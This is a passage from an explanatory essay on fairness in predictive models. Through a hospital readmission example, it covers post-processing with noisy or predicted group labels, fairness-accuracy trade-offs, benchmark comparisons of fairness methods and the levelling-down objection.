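The first assumption is the main concern, because the method can overcorrect when it fails. In a counterexample by Awasthi and colleagues, the model flags 65% of cases in group 0 and 60% in group 1, and never flags a non-case. Of the group 0 cases that the model misses, the records wrongly put 15% in group 1. These are about 5% of all group 0 cases, and every other group label is correct. Each error removes a miss from group 0 and adds one to group 1, so the gap appears to be 11.6 points instead of 5. The method then lowers group 0's rate to 54%, which is 6 points below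 group 1's.

In a hospital, errors in recorded ethnicity could easily be related to the model's decisions, for example if staff record ethnicity less carefully for emergency admissions and the model also uses the type of admission. Awasthi and colleagues consider it plausible to assume no such relationship when the recorded group and the model's decision come from different information, such as a surname used to guess race and an income used to judge creditworthiness.

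In an experiment on 1,885 people's drug use, researchers guessed gender from two personality scores and were wrong 40% of the time. Adjusting the predictor with these guesses still helped a little. For benzodiazepines, the gap in error rates between men and women fell from 7.4 to 6.4 percentage points among users and from 13.2 to 10.0 among non-users. For cannabis, the gap among non-users rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points, which the researchers attribute to the small sample. In a test on census income data, they made the errors in the group labels depend on the model's mistakes, and the gap grew sharply even at moderate noise levels.

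Noisy group labels usually reduce accuracy less than correct ones, because the method changes fewer decisions. This smaller loss is no advantage if the aim was to close the gap between groups. The theorem still requires the true group at prediction, so it is useful when records are poor but not when the law bans using group membership.

### Predicting the group

Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, remove that requirement by replacing the group with its estimated probability given the features, called the group propensity. For demographic parity, each person's cutoff is the average of the group cutoffs, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose the cutoffs are 0.58 for group 0 and 0.46 for group 1. An emergency patient with a 60% chance of being in group 0 gets a cutoff of 0.6 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.53. A planned admission with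 a 14% chance gets 0.48.

Equal opportunity compares only the patients who return, so the rule needs the probability of each group among returning patients with the same features. It is also the weights on missed cases that have to be averaged, not the cutoffs. In the notation of the readmission example, their rule becomes

$$\text{flag if } \mu(x) > \frac{1}{1 + m(x)}, \qquad m(x) = \sum_a P(A=a \mid Y=1, X=x)\, m_a$$

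where $\mu(x)$ is the probability of returning given the features alone. With weights of 1.25 and 0.5, a patient who is equally likely to belong to either group gets an average weight of 0.875 and a cutoff of 0.53. The hospital can't simply reuse the weights it fitted with known groups, because blended cutoffs separate the groups less. Xian and Zhao find new ones with a linear program. This step needs only features and the two sets of predictions, but training the group predictor still takes people whose group is known.

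Their sensitivity theorem gives the price of a poor group predictor. Let $\alpha$ be the gap the hospital tolerates. To measure the predictor's error $\varepsilon$, divide the true and estimated probabilities of belonging to a group by their averages, then take the average absolute difference between the two over all patients. The largest such difference for any group is $\varepsilon$. If the risk predictions are correct, the real gap is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$, and the error rate exceeds that of the best rule within the tolerance by at most

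$$2\min\left(1-\alpha,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha+\varepsilon}\right)$$

The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

| Tolerated gap | Largest real gap | Bound on added error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 21 points | 10 points |
| 10 points | 11 points | 18 points |
| 5 points | 6 points | 33 points |
| 1 point | 2 points | 100 points |

The bound is loose, and its last row gives no guarantee. The rate at which the bound rises as the tolerance shrinks is the important part. Xian and Zhao construct cases where the loss grows at this rate, up to a constant factor.

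This is because a rule with a real gap of 5 points may appear to have a gap of 6 when the hospital measures it with estimated groups. As in the proof, the hospital can bring the apparent gap back to 5 by giving one person in six a fixed decision regardless of their features, which shrinks every difference between the groups by a sixth. If the tolerance is 1 point and the apparent gap is 2, this method gives half of all patients the fixed decision. The hospital may find a less drastic solution, but one doesn't always exist.

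Small groups make $\varepsilon$ larger. If the estimated probabilities are off by one percentage point on average, $\varepsilon$ can be as high as 0.07 for a group that makes up 30% of patients. Group 0's returning patients are only 10% of the total, so for equal opportunity the same error could raise $\varepsilon$ to 0.2.

The gap can meet the tolerance even if the group predictor is wrong about some individuals, as long as it is calibrated among people with the same predicted risk. For example, among patients with the same predicted risk and an estimated group probability of 0.6, 60% must belong to the group. In experiments on four sources of data, including 1.66 million census records, calibrating the group predictor often, but not always, improved fairness or accuracy. Rules that used the actual group reached smaller gaps in most cases.

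People can also belong to several groups at once, such as a racial group and a sex. Ten overlapping groups allow up to 1,024 combinations, too many to fit a cutoff for each. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that for several criteria the best rule needs only one number per group.

None of these methods is a safe way around a legal ban. A rule that estimates a person's race and changes the cutoff accordingly still makes the decision depend on race, though less precisely, and a court may well treat it the same as a rule that uses recorded race. Predicted groups are more useful where the law allows group-specific treatment but the hospital lacks records of group membership.

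### One rule for everyone

If the hospital may use neither the group nor an estimate of it, it can't recentre each group separately. Adding the same $c$ days to every prediction won't narrow the gap either, because the MSEs rise from 9 and 4 to $9 + c^2$ and $4 + c^2$, which still differ by 5. A common shift changes the gap only if the groups' average residuals differ.

The hospital can still use different shifts for different kinds of admission. Emergencies are 70% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, so shifting emergency predictions hurts group 0 more, while shifting planned ones hurts group 1 more. With a shift of $s$ for planned admissions only, the errors are equal when

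$$9 + 0.3s^2 = 4 + 0.8s^2$$

The solution is $s = \sqrt{10}$, or 3.16 days, which gives both groups an MSE of 12. Also changing the emergency predictions would only raise the errors. When the hospital could use group membership, it equalized the errors at an MSE of 9. The ban therefore raises the MSE by 3 for both groups, including the one that was already worse off.

Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, explain when this happens. They describe each rule by its pair of group errors. One pair dominates another if neither group's error is larger, the gap between their errors is no larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. The fairness–accuracy frontier is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates.

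The shape of the fairness-accuracy frontier depends on which group has the lower error under the shared rule that is best for each group. The inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower error under its own best rule, and group-skewed if one group has the lower error under both rules. Liang and colleagues prove that raising both groups' errors to narrow the gap can be optimal only when the inputs are group-skewed. When they are group-balanced, any rule that does this is worse than some other rule by every standard they consider.

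The hospital's inputs are skewed because the same predictions are best for both groups and give group 0 the larger error. Group membership also adds no information about a patient's stay once the type of admission is known. Liang and colleagues prove that for such inputs, every step towards equality raises both groups' errors. But if the rule can use group membership, the worse-off group keeps its lowest possible error everywhere on the frontier.

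One of their examples shows how much a ban can cost. A score is either 0 or 1, and half of each group has the outcome. Predicting the outcome from the score is wrong for a quarter of one group and a third of the other. Suppose a shared rule flags a fraction $u$ of people with a score of 0 and a fraction $v$ of those with a score of 1. The error rates work out to

$$\frac12 - \frac{v-u}{4} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac12 - \frac{v-u}{6}$$

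The two groups' error rates are equal only if $u = v$, in which case the rule ignores the score and is wrong half the time in both groups. A rule that used group membership could equalize the error rates at one third.

### Changing the weights on features

With balanced inputs, a shared rule can equalize errors by changing each feature's weight, without making both groups worse off, as a second example with two features shows.

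Suppose half of each group lives alone and, independently, half has kidney disease. The average stay is 5 days in both groups. In group 1, patients who live alone stay 2 days longer than average, the others stay 2 days less, and kidney disease makes no difference. In group 0, patients with kidney disease stay 3 days longer than average, the others stay 3 days less, and living alone makes no difference. The remaining variance is 1 in both groups, and 70% of patients are in group 1.

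A linear rule shared by both groups must trade one group's error against the other's. If $w$ is the weight on group 1's error, the best shared rule adds or subtracts $2w$ days for living alone and $3(1-w)$ days for kidney disease. Its MSE is then $1 + 13(1-w)^2$ in group 1 and $1 + 13w^2$ in group 0.

| Rule | MSE, group 1 | MSE, group 0 | Overall MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rule for each group | 1 | 1 | 1 |
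| Shared rule, $w$ = 0.7 | 2.17 | 7.37 | 3.73 |
| The same rule plus one day for everyone | 3.17 | 8.37 | 4.73 |
| Shared rule, $w$ = 0.5 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Ordinary training gives the second row, because it weights the groups by size. Adding a day to every prediction makes the predictions worse for both groups and leaves the gap at 5.2. Changing the weight to 0.5 closes the gap by making group 0's predictions better and group 1's worse. The final rule doesn't use a patient's group, but the hospital needs group data to choose $w$. Globus-Harris and colleagues describe this kind of use in design as permissible in lending.

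The first row shows that the ban caused this gap. Since the groups' stays depend on different features, a rule that used the group would have equal errors from the start. More generally, *Algorithm Design* (2026), the version of the frontier paper published in May 2026, concludes that for regulators who control a model's inputs but not the model itself, banning group identity is strictly worse than allowing it in some form, unless the inputs are group-skewed.

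Fallah and colleagues give a test for linear models with squared error. The inputs are balanced if the difference between the groups' noise variances is no larger than the extra error each group would have under the other group's best rule. In the kidney example, the noise is the same in both groups, so the condition holds. In the emergency example, the condition fails because the groups have the same best rule, so swapping rules adds no error, but their average variances differ by 5.

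### Estimation error in a shared rule

A hospital has to estimate the shared rule from data, and a small mistake can move a lot of error from one group to the other. Suppose the hospital aims for the rule with $w = 0.5$, which adds or subtracts 1 day for living alone and 1.5 for kidney disease, but estimates 1.1 and 1.35 instead. Both groups would have had an MSE of 4.25, but group 1's falls to 3.63 and group 0's rises to 4.93. The average increases by only 0.03, but the two MSEs now differ by 1.3.

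Fallah and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The target rule minimizes a weighted average of the two groups' errors, so a small mistake in the coefficients raises that average only in proportion to the square of the mistake. Each group's own error usually changes in direct proportion to the mistake, falling for one group and rising for the other. A hospital that looks only at the weighted average could therefore miss most of the increase in one group's error.

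With 1,000 patients from group 1 and 200 from group 0, a least-squares fit at $w = 0.5$ would typically leave a gap of about 0.54 in the kidney example, and either group could be worse off. Part of this error comes from chance correlations between the two features in the sample. Fallah and colleagues prove that if the hospital already knows how the features are distributed, perhaps from a large set of admission records, it should fit each group separately and then combine the two fits using the known distributions. The typical gap would then fall to about 0.28.

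Collecting equal numbers of patients from each group doesn't guarantee that estimation error will affect the groups equally. Both groups use the same rule, so data from either one help both. When the feature distributions are known, the expected increase in error is larger for the group whose features vary more in the directions where the coefficients are uncertain. If the features vary in the same way in both groups, the expected increases are equal even if the sample sizes are very different. These are averages over possible samples, though. In any one large sample, under somewhat stronger assumptions, a given group has close to an even chance of a lower error than the target rule would give it.

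The hospital may also want to compare several values of the weight $w$, which normally raises the risk of choosing one that looks good by luck. Fallah and colleagues bound the estimation error for all weights at once, so their guarantee still holds for a weight chosen after seeing the results. In large samples, quadrupling the number of patients in both groups roughly halves the bound. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) gives auditors a way to estimate the frontier from data and check whether an existing model's group errors lie on it.

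## What equal error costs and who pays

Equalizing errors usually makes a model less accurate overall. For MSE, the size of this price follows from the earlier proof. Group 1's MSE goes up by the whole gap $G$, group 0's stays where it is, and group 1 is a share $p_1$ of all patients, so the overall MSE rises by

$$p_1 G$$

In the hospital, the added error is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points. If the hospital tolerates a gap of $t$, the added error falls to $p_1(G - t)$. Each point of the gap that it closes adds 0.7 points of error, whether the remaining gap is large or small.

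The price also depends on how large the better-served group is.

| Group 1's share of patients | Overall MSE before | Overall MSE after | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 70% | 5.5 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 7.5 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 9 | 0.5 |

The overall MSE rises by only 6% in the last row. But in every row the whole increase comes from group 1, whose MSE goes from 4 to 9, which means a typical miss of three days instead of two. When group 1 is small, reporting only the overall figure hides this, so a hospital should report each group's error before and after the adjustment.

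### When the first steps are cheap

Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, has a different kind of price. Suppose the scores are calibrated, and a missed case is as bad as an unnecessary call. An appendix by Cruz and Hardt works out how a group's losses change with its threshold $t$. If $p(t)$ is the density of patients with a predicted probability of $t$, the share of wrong decisions changes at the rate

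$$p(t)\,(2t - 1)$$

The slope of the error rate is zero at the best threshold, 0.5, but the slope of the true positive rate is not. A small move away from 0.5 therefore changes the true positive rate a lot while adding very few mistakes.

For example, take 1,000 patients of whom 300 return, and suppose 100 of the 1,000 have probabilities spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.5.

| New threshold | Extra patients flagged | Added mistakes | Rise in true positive rate |
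|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.7 points |
| 0.45 | 50 | 2.5 | 7.9 points |
| 0.40 | 100 | 10 | 15 points |

The first 10 patients below the 0.5 threshold are almost as likely to return as not, so flagging them adds few errors on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 adds 11 times as many errors per point of true positive rate, on average, as lowering it to 0.49. The first increase in errors is small only if some patients have probabilities just below the threshold. The hospital's readmission model gives three probabilities per group, none close to 0.5, so even the first step adds a noticeable number of errors.

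Under equal MSE, shifting group 1's predictions closes the gap by exactly the error it adds, even though squared error is flat at its minimum too. A shift of a tenth of a day adds only 0.01 to the group's MSE, but it also closes only 0.01 of the gap.

Demographic parity for numeric predictions behaves more like equal opportunity. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* compares the groups' predictions at the same rank, such as the median of each group, and limits how far apart they may be. Suppose the distance is $D$ and the analyst permits a distance of $\epsilon$. With two groups and the root-mean-square version of the distance, the formulas in the paper give a rise in overall MSE of

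$$p_0\,p_1\,(D - \epsilon)^2$$

Closing half the distance therefore loses a quarter as much accuracy as closing all of it. The simulations are consistent with this. In one, a tolerance of half the original distance removed almost half of the gap on new data and raised MSE by about a quarter as much as closing the full distance. In a test on California incomes with White and non-White adults, a similar tolerance lost 39% as much accuracy as closing the full distance. The full loss was small, though, at 1.3% of the model's $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that its predictions explain.

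The burden also falls differently under the two criteria: demographic parity shifts the smaller group's predictions more, while equal MSE puts the whole burden on the more accurately predicted group, whatever its size. For example, if group 0's predictions are two days longer than group 1's at every rank, exact demographic parity lowers group 0's by 1.4 days and raises group 1's by 0.6. Group 0 has 30% of the patients, but its predictions move 70% of the two-day gap. In the paper's simulation with three groups, at half the original distance, the smallest group's predictions moved almost three times as far as the largest group's.

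### Would another method be cheaper?

These losses assume good predictions and the best possible adjustment. Researchers have proposed many ways of training a model to be fair from the start, often claiming that these methods lose less accuracy than post-processing. Cruz and Hardt tested this claim for equalized odds, which requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups.

Cruz and Hardt take their main data from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large US government survey. They use it to predict a person's income, employment, public health coverage, commuting time and change of address, as five separate tasks with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. They also use a survey of medical spending, with 49,075 records, to predict who will use many medical services. All groups are defined by race. They ran the five census tasks once with the four largest groups and once with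 the two largest, and the medical survey brings the total to 11 comparisons.

They trained 1,000 models for each comparison, or 11,000 in all. They paired four ordinary types of model, from logistic regression to gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), with five fairness methods, two that change the data and three that change the training. They trained each of the 20 combinations 50 times, with randomly chosen settings.

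Cruz and Hardt found two faults in earlier comparisons of post-processing with other fairness methods. First, post-processing usually had to equalize error exactly, while the other methods could leave a gap between groups and so keep more accuracy. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a linear program that finds the best group thresholds for any tolerated gap. Second, the other methods often started from a better underlying model, so their advantage may have had nothing to do with how they treated fairness.

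They invented "unprocessing" to remove the second fault. For every trained model, including those trained to be fair, they chose the group thresholds that maximized its accuracy with no fairness requirement. The resulting accuracy shows how informative the model's scores are. They then picked the most accurate model, regardless of fairness, and set its thresholds again for each tolerated gap in steps of one percentage point. Finally, they compared the results with all 1,000 original models on data not used for training or selection.

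In every comparison, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every size of error gap between groups, within the margins of error. Fitting its thresholds usually took seconds once the scores existed, while one of the fairness methods took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting. Allowing a small gap can also remove the need for random decisions. In one illustration, exact equalized odds required them, but they were unnecessary when a gap of five points was allowed.

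Fairness-aware training can still be useful. In three of the five census tasks with four groups, the model that was most accurate after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. A hospital that can train its own models should include such methods among its candidates, choose the model with the best scores, and then set the thresholds.

Cruz and Hardt's study doesn't cover images or text, where scores may be further from the true probabilities. The margins of error were wide on the medical survey, the smallest dataset, and they could test only methods with usable code. They looked at yes-or-no decisions, so their result doesn't show how best to equalize errors measured in days or errors in the probabilities that doctors read.

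Later work suggests that the last limit matters. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared Cruz and Hardt's software with nine other methods, using neural networks. One test on the health coverage data required the share flagged in every sex, age and racial group to be within 10% of the overall share. Cruz and Hardt's software was 77.5% accurate, against 78.8% for the unadjusted model. The only other method that met the requirement was 49.6% accurate.

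The result was very different for scores. Defrance and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. The unadjusted model did so 81% of the time and Cruz and Hardt's method about 69%, while one method designed for scores showed no drop. The drop for Cruz and Hardt's method is expected, because its thresholds turn a detailed score into a yes or a no. A hospital that shows doctors a probability therefore can't rely on the benchmark's main result.

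A second experiment in *ABCFair* casts doubt on whether fairness reduces accuracy as much as it appears to. The data covered 856 students and had two sets of labels: people's guesses about how each student would do at school, and the actual results. The models learned from the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the guesses but more accurate when judged against the actual results. The dataset is small, but if the hospital's records contain a bias against one group, part of the measured loss of accuracy may come from no longer reproducing that bias.

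### What adjustment has cost on real problems

The best evidence on cost outside benchmarks comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They worked with agencies that can help only a fixed number of people:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of going back to jail.
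- San José, California, couldn't inspect all of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out.

A fourth problem used public data on school projects that needed donations. For each problem, the researchers used records from one period to set a threshold for each group that equalized true positive rates while keeping the total number selected fixed. They then tested the thresholds on a later period.

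The unadjusted models had large gaps between groups in all four problems. In Johnson County, the chosen models listed white people who later went back to jail at 1.4 to 2 times the rate of Black people who did. After the adjustment, the ratio was close to one. Accuracy, measured as the share of people on the list who turned out to need help, changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems. Results for Hispanic people, about 11% of each cohort, varied more.

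When the length of the list is fixed, everyone added from one group takes the place of someone from another. The county would have reached about as many people in need as before, because the first swaps exchange people with nearly the same risk, but some white people would have lost help they would otherwise have received. The hospital's readmission scores are too coarse for such close swaps. With 200 calls for every 1,000 patients, equalizing the true positive rates would lower the number of returning patients reached from 150 to about 140, because the nurses would have to replace patients scored at 0.60 and 0.80 with patients scored at 0.45.

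These tests used historical records, so they show what the lists would have contained, not what happened to the people on them. Evidence from hospitals is thinner. HIMSS's *Equitable Healthcare* (2026), a session summary from a health technology conference, describes a project on two commercial models, one for asthma-related emergency visits and one for unplanned readmissions. The team tried two kinds of post-processing and preferred adjusting thresholds. According to the summary, this significantly reduced differences in true positive rates while maintaining accuracy and the number of alerts. The summary supports the claim that a hospital with few resources can make this adjustment, but it gives no figures for estimating any loss of accuracy or change in the number of alerts.

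*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes an adjustment to LinkedIn's live recruiting search that makes the results representative by gender. In a three-week test in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, the less represented gender's share of the top 100 candidates came very close to the target. This is good evidence that adjusting outputs works at scale, but the adjustment equalizes representation rather than error rates.

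### The levelling-down objection

Equalizing MSE in the hospital makes group 1's predictions worse without improving group 0's. Philosophers call this levelling down, and some object that reducing inequality isn't worthwhile if it only makes the better-off worse off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces this objection to Derek Parfit, among others.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that most fairness measures record only the difference between groups, so a method can satisfy them by making one group worse off ("levelling down") as easily as by improving the other. They call the result "strict egalitarianism by default", because developers end up valuing only equality without having decided to. They object that levelling down harms people needlessly where accuracy matters in itself, as in medicine. They also argue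 that it shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, can stigmatize them, and wastes a chance to help groups that have long been worse off. They don't rule out that levelling down could sometimes be right, but they think it can rarely be justified in practice and that developers don't collect the evidence needed to justify it.

Equalizing error can even hurt both groups. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) reports a simulation in which a method for equalizing the share of flags that are wrong raised that share in both groups.

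Equal opportunity has mixed effects. In the readmission example, lowering the threshold for group 1, the worse-served group, gets a call to 45 more of its returning patients, but raising the threshold for group 0 takes the call away from 15 of its returning patients. If the nurses have time for everyone, those 15 lose their call only to make the rates match.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with "minimum rate constraints", which require every group to reach an acceptable level but allow groups to exceed it. The table applies these constraints to the readmission model.

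| Rule | Group 1's cases flagged | Group 0's cases flagged | Calls per 1,000 patients | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.5 | 37.5% | 75% | 200 | 200 |
| Equal rates, fewest mistakes | 60% | 60% | 275 | 215 |
| At least 60% in each group | 60% | 75% | 300 | 210 |
| Equal rates at group 0's level | 75% | 75% | 488 | 338 |

The minimum gives group 1 the same rate as the most accurate way of equalizing the rates, with fewer mistakes and no loss to group 0. It needs 25 more calls and leaves a gap of 15 points between the groups. Raising group 1's rate to match group 0's is often unattractive because, as the last row shows, the nurses would have to make well over twice as many calls as at the start.

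One reply to the objection draws on Hardt and colleagues' 2016 argument that equal error rates shift the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has an incentive to improve the model. The MSE formulas show how strong this incentive is. Without a fairness requirement, a one-point improvement in group 0's MSE lowers overall MSE by only 0.3 points, compared with 0.7 for group 1. Under exact equality, overall MSE equals group 0's MSE, so the same improvement lowers it by a full point, while improving predictions for group 1 doesn't lower it. This gives the hospital a strong reason to collect data that would help group 0.

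That argument works only if someone both cares about the overall figure and can improve the model. A hospital using a vendor's model may be able to do little beyond recentring, which makes predictions worse for group 1's patients and doesn't affect the vendor. The incentive also doesn't require making anyone worse off. A hospital that judged its model only by the worse-served group's error would value a point of improvement in group 0 just as highly, and could leave group 1's predictions as they are.

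The other reply is that groups can share the burden of some errors. Cruz and Hardt write that under ordinary training some groups "seem to bear the brunt of uncertainty". A tax office that has to audit 1,000 people will inevitably audit some who owe nothing. If most of those mistaken audits fall on one group, moving some of them to another group relieves the first. Likewise, when a nurse has 200 calls to make, a call taken from group 0 goes to someone in group 1.

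The levelling-down objection is much weaker when the extra error in one group reduces the error in the other. This happens when the number of audits or calls is fixed. It doesn't happen with predicted days, because nobody in group 0 gets a better prediction when the hospital adds 2.24 days to group 1's predictions.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests keeping the equality requirement but adding a minimum level of performance for each group, which rules out levelling down the better-off group. In the length-of-stay example, the two requirements conflict. If group 1's MSE may not rise above 4, no predictor can equalize the errors, because group 0's MSE can't fall below 9. If group 1's MSE may rise to 6, the gap can shrink only to 3. The minimum then protects group 1, and the hospital has to decide whether narrowing the gap justifies raising group 1's MSE by 2.

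### Ceilings and worst-group targets

Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, make predictions as accurate as possible while keeping each group's error within a set limit, an approach they call bounded group loss. The limit can differ between groups, and a group already below its limit does not have to get worse. Their method trains the predictor repeatedly with different weights on the groups, so it requires access to the training process.

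Setting a ceiling on every group's error is closely related to minimizing the worst group's error. If the hospital lowers a common ceiling until no model can meet it, the last achievable value is the smallest possible worst-group error. Agarwal and colleagues also aim for overall accuracy. In the length-of-stay example, the worst group's MSE is 9 whether group 1's is 4 or 8.9, so an algorithm that minimizes only the worst group's error could return either model.

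The table compares the targets in two examples. In the first, the hospital's predictions are already the best possible in each group. The second is the kidney disease example from the last section, where both groups must share one rule, and changing that rule can lower one group's error while raising the other's. Each cell gives the MSE for group 1, group 0 and all patients.

| Target | Best predictions for each group | One shared rule |
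|---|---|---|
| Lowest overall error | 4, 9, 5.5 | 2.17, 7.37, 3.73 |
| No group above 5 | impossible | 3.58, 5, 4.00 |
| Smallest worst-group error | 4, 9, 5.5 | 4.25, 4.25, 4.25 |
| Equal errors | 9, 9, 9 | 4.25, 4.25, 4.25 |

With the shared rule, the worst-group target also leads to equal errors, because the rule can keep lowering group 0's error by raising group 1's until the two are equal. Where no such trade is possible, requiring equal errors raises group 1's error without helping group 0, which the worst-group target doesn't require. A hospital that adopts the worst-group target therefore gets equal errors when equalizing them helps group 0.

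When a group can't get below its error ceiling, marked "impossible" in the table, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the developer needs more data on that group or more informative features. A hospital with a fixed model can also use a ceiling to identify groups the model predicts poorly for. Suppose home care can cope with a typical error of 2.5 days, which is an MSE of 6.25, and only group 1's predictions are accurate enough. The hospital could then schedule group 0's home care by hand until it has a better model, which helps these patients without worsening everyone else's predictions.

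Bounded group loss requires choosing a ceiling on error, which is difficult because it means judging how much error is acceptable. Requiring equal error avoids that judgement. A high ceiling also allows a large gap between groups to remain. Bounded group loss has been tested less than group thresholds, since the experiments in *Fair Regression* concern demographic parity.

### Do unequal error rates show unequal treatment?

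Corbett-Davies and Goel raise a more basic objection in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). Even if a decision maker treats people with equal risk the same way, error rates will usually differ between groups because the groups have different distributions of risk.

In the readmission example, the model's probabilities are correct, and the hospital at first phones every patient whose probability is above 0.5, regardless of group. It reaches 75% of the patients in group 0 who are later readmitted, but only 37.5% of those in group 1. Patients with the same risk are treated the same in both groups. The rates differ because many of group 1's readmitted patients had a probability of only 0.16, which is too low for a call in either group.

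Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the decision maker's threshold for helping someone, and a different standard for one group would show up there. A true positive rate averages over all the cases, including those far from the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that such rates reflect the shapes of the risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions, and are often poor proxies for fairness to individuals or for social well-being.

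Cruz and Hardt's appendix also gives an argument against the remedy. It shows that for calibrated scores, the threshold that minimizes each group's own losses depends only on how bad the two kinds of mistake are, so it is the same for every group. With thresholds of 0.67 for group 0 and 0.44 for group 1, a group 0 patient at 0.60 gets no call while a group 1 patient at 0.45 does, and each group has more wrong decisions than with a shared threshold of 0.5.

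The same reasoning applies to predicted days. The MSE gap of 5 comes entirely from group 0's larger share of emergencies, so it isn't evidence that the model treats anyone badly.

I think the strongest answer is that a risk distribution depends on the information available to the model as well as on the patients. Suppose a new blood test divides the 500 patients in group 1 with a probability of 0.16 into 80 with a probability of 0.70 and 420 with a probability of about 0.06. With the same patients and the same threshold of 0.5, the hospital now reaches 65.5% of group 1's returning patients instead of 37.5%, and the gap shrinks from 37.5 points to 9.5. The old gap did reflect the risk distributions, but those distributions were partly a result of not having the test.

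A hospital that dismissed the gap in error rates as a matter of risk distributions would never have looked for the test. This example supports a view that Cruz and Hardt attribute to the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, that error rates should be used to diagnose problems rather than be adjusted directly.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's example of equal treatment also depends on the probabilities being right. If the records miss many of group 1's returns, perhaps because those patients go to other hospitals, the model will learn probabilities that are too low, and a single threshold will deny calls to patients whose true risk is above it. Comparing recorded outcomes near the threshold or true positive rates won't reveal this, because both comparisons use the same incomplete records. The hospital has to check the records before it can claim that it treats patients at equal risk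 equally.

A single threshold can be the right policy and still leave one group with most of the missed cases. Of group 1's returning patients, 62.5% get no call, against 25% in group 0. Explaining the gap by the groups' risk distributions doesn't help the patients who were missed. Someone who thinks people in equal need should have an equal chance of help will see the gap as a reason to act. It is a better reason to find more of group 1's cases, through a new test or more calls, than to find fewer of group 0's.
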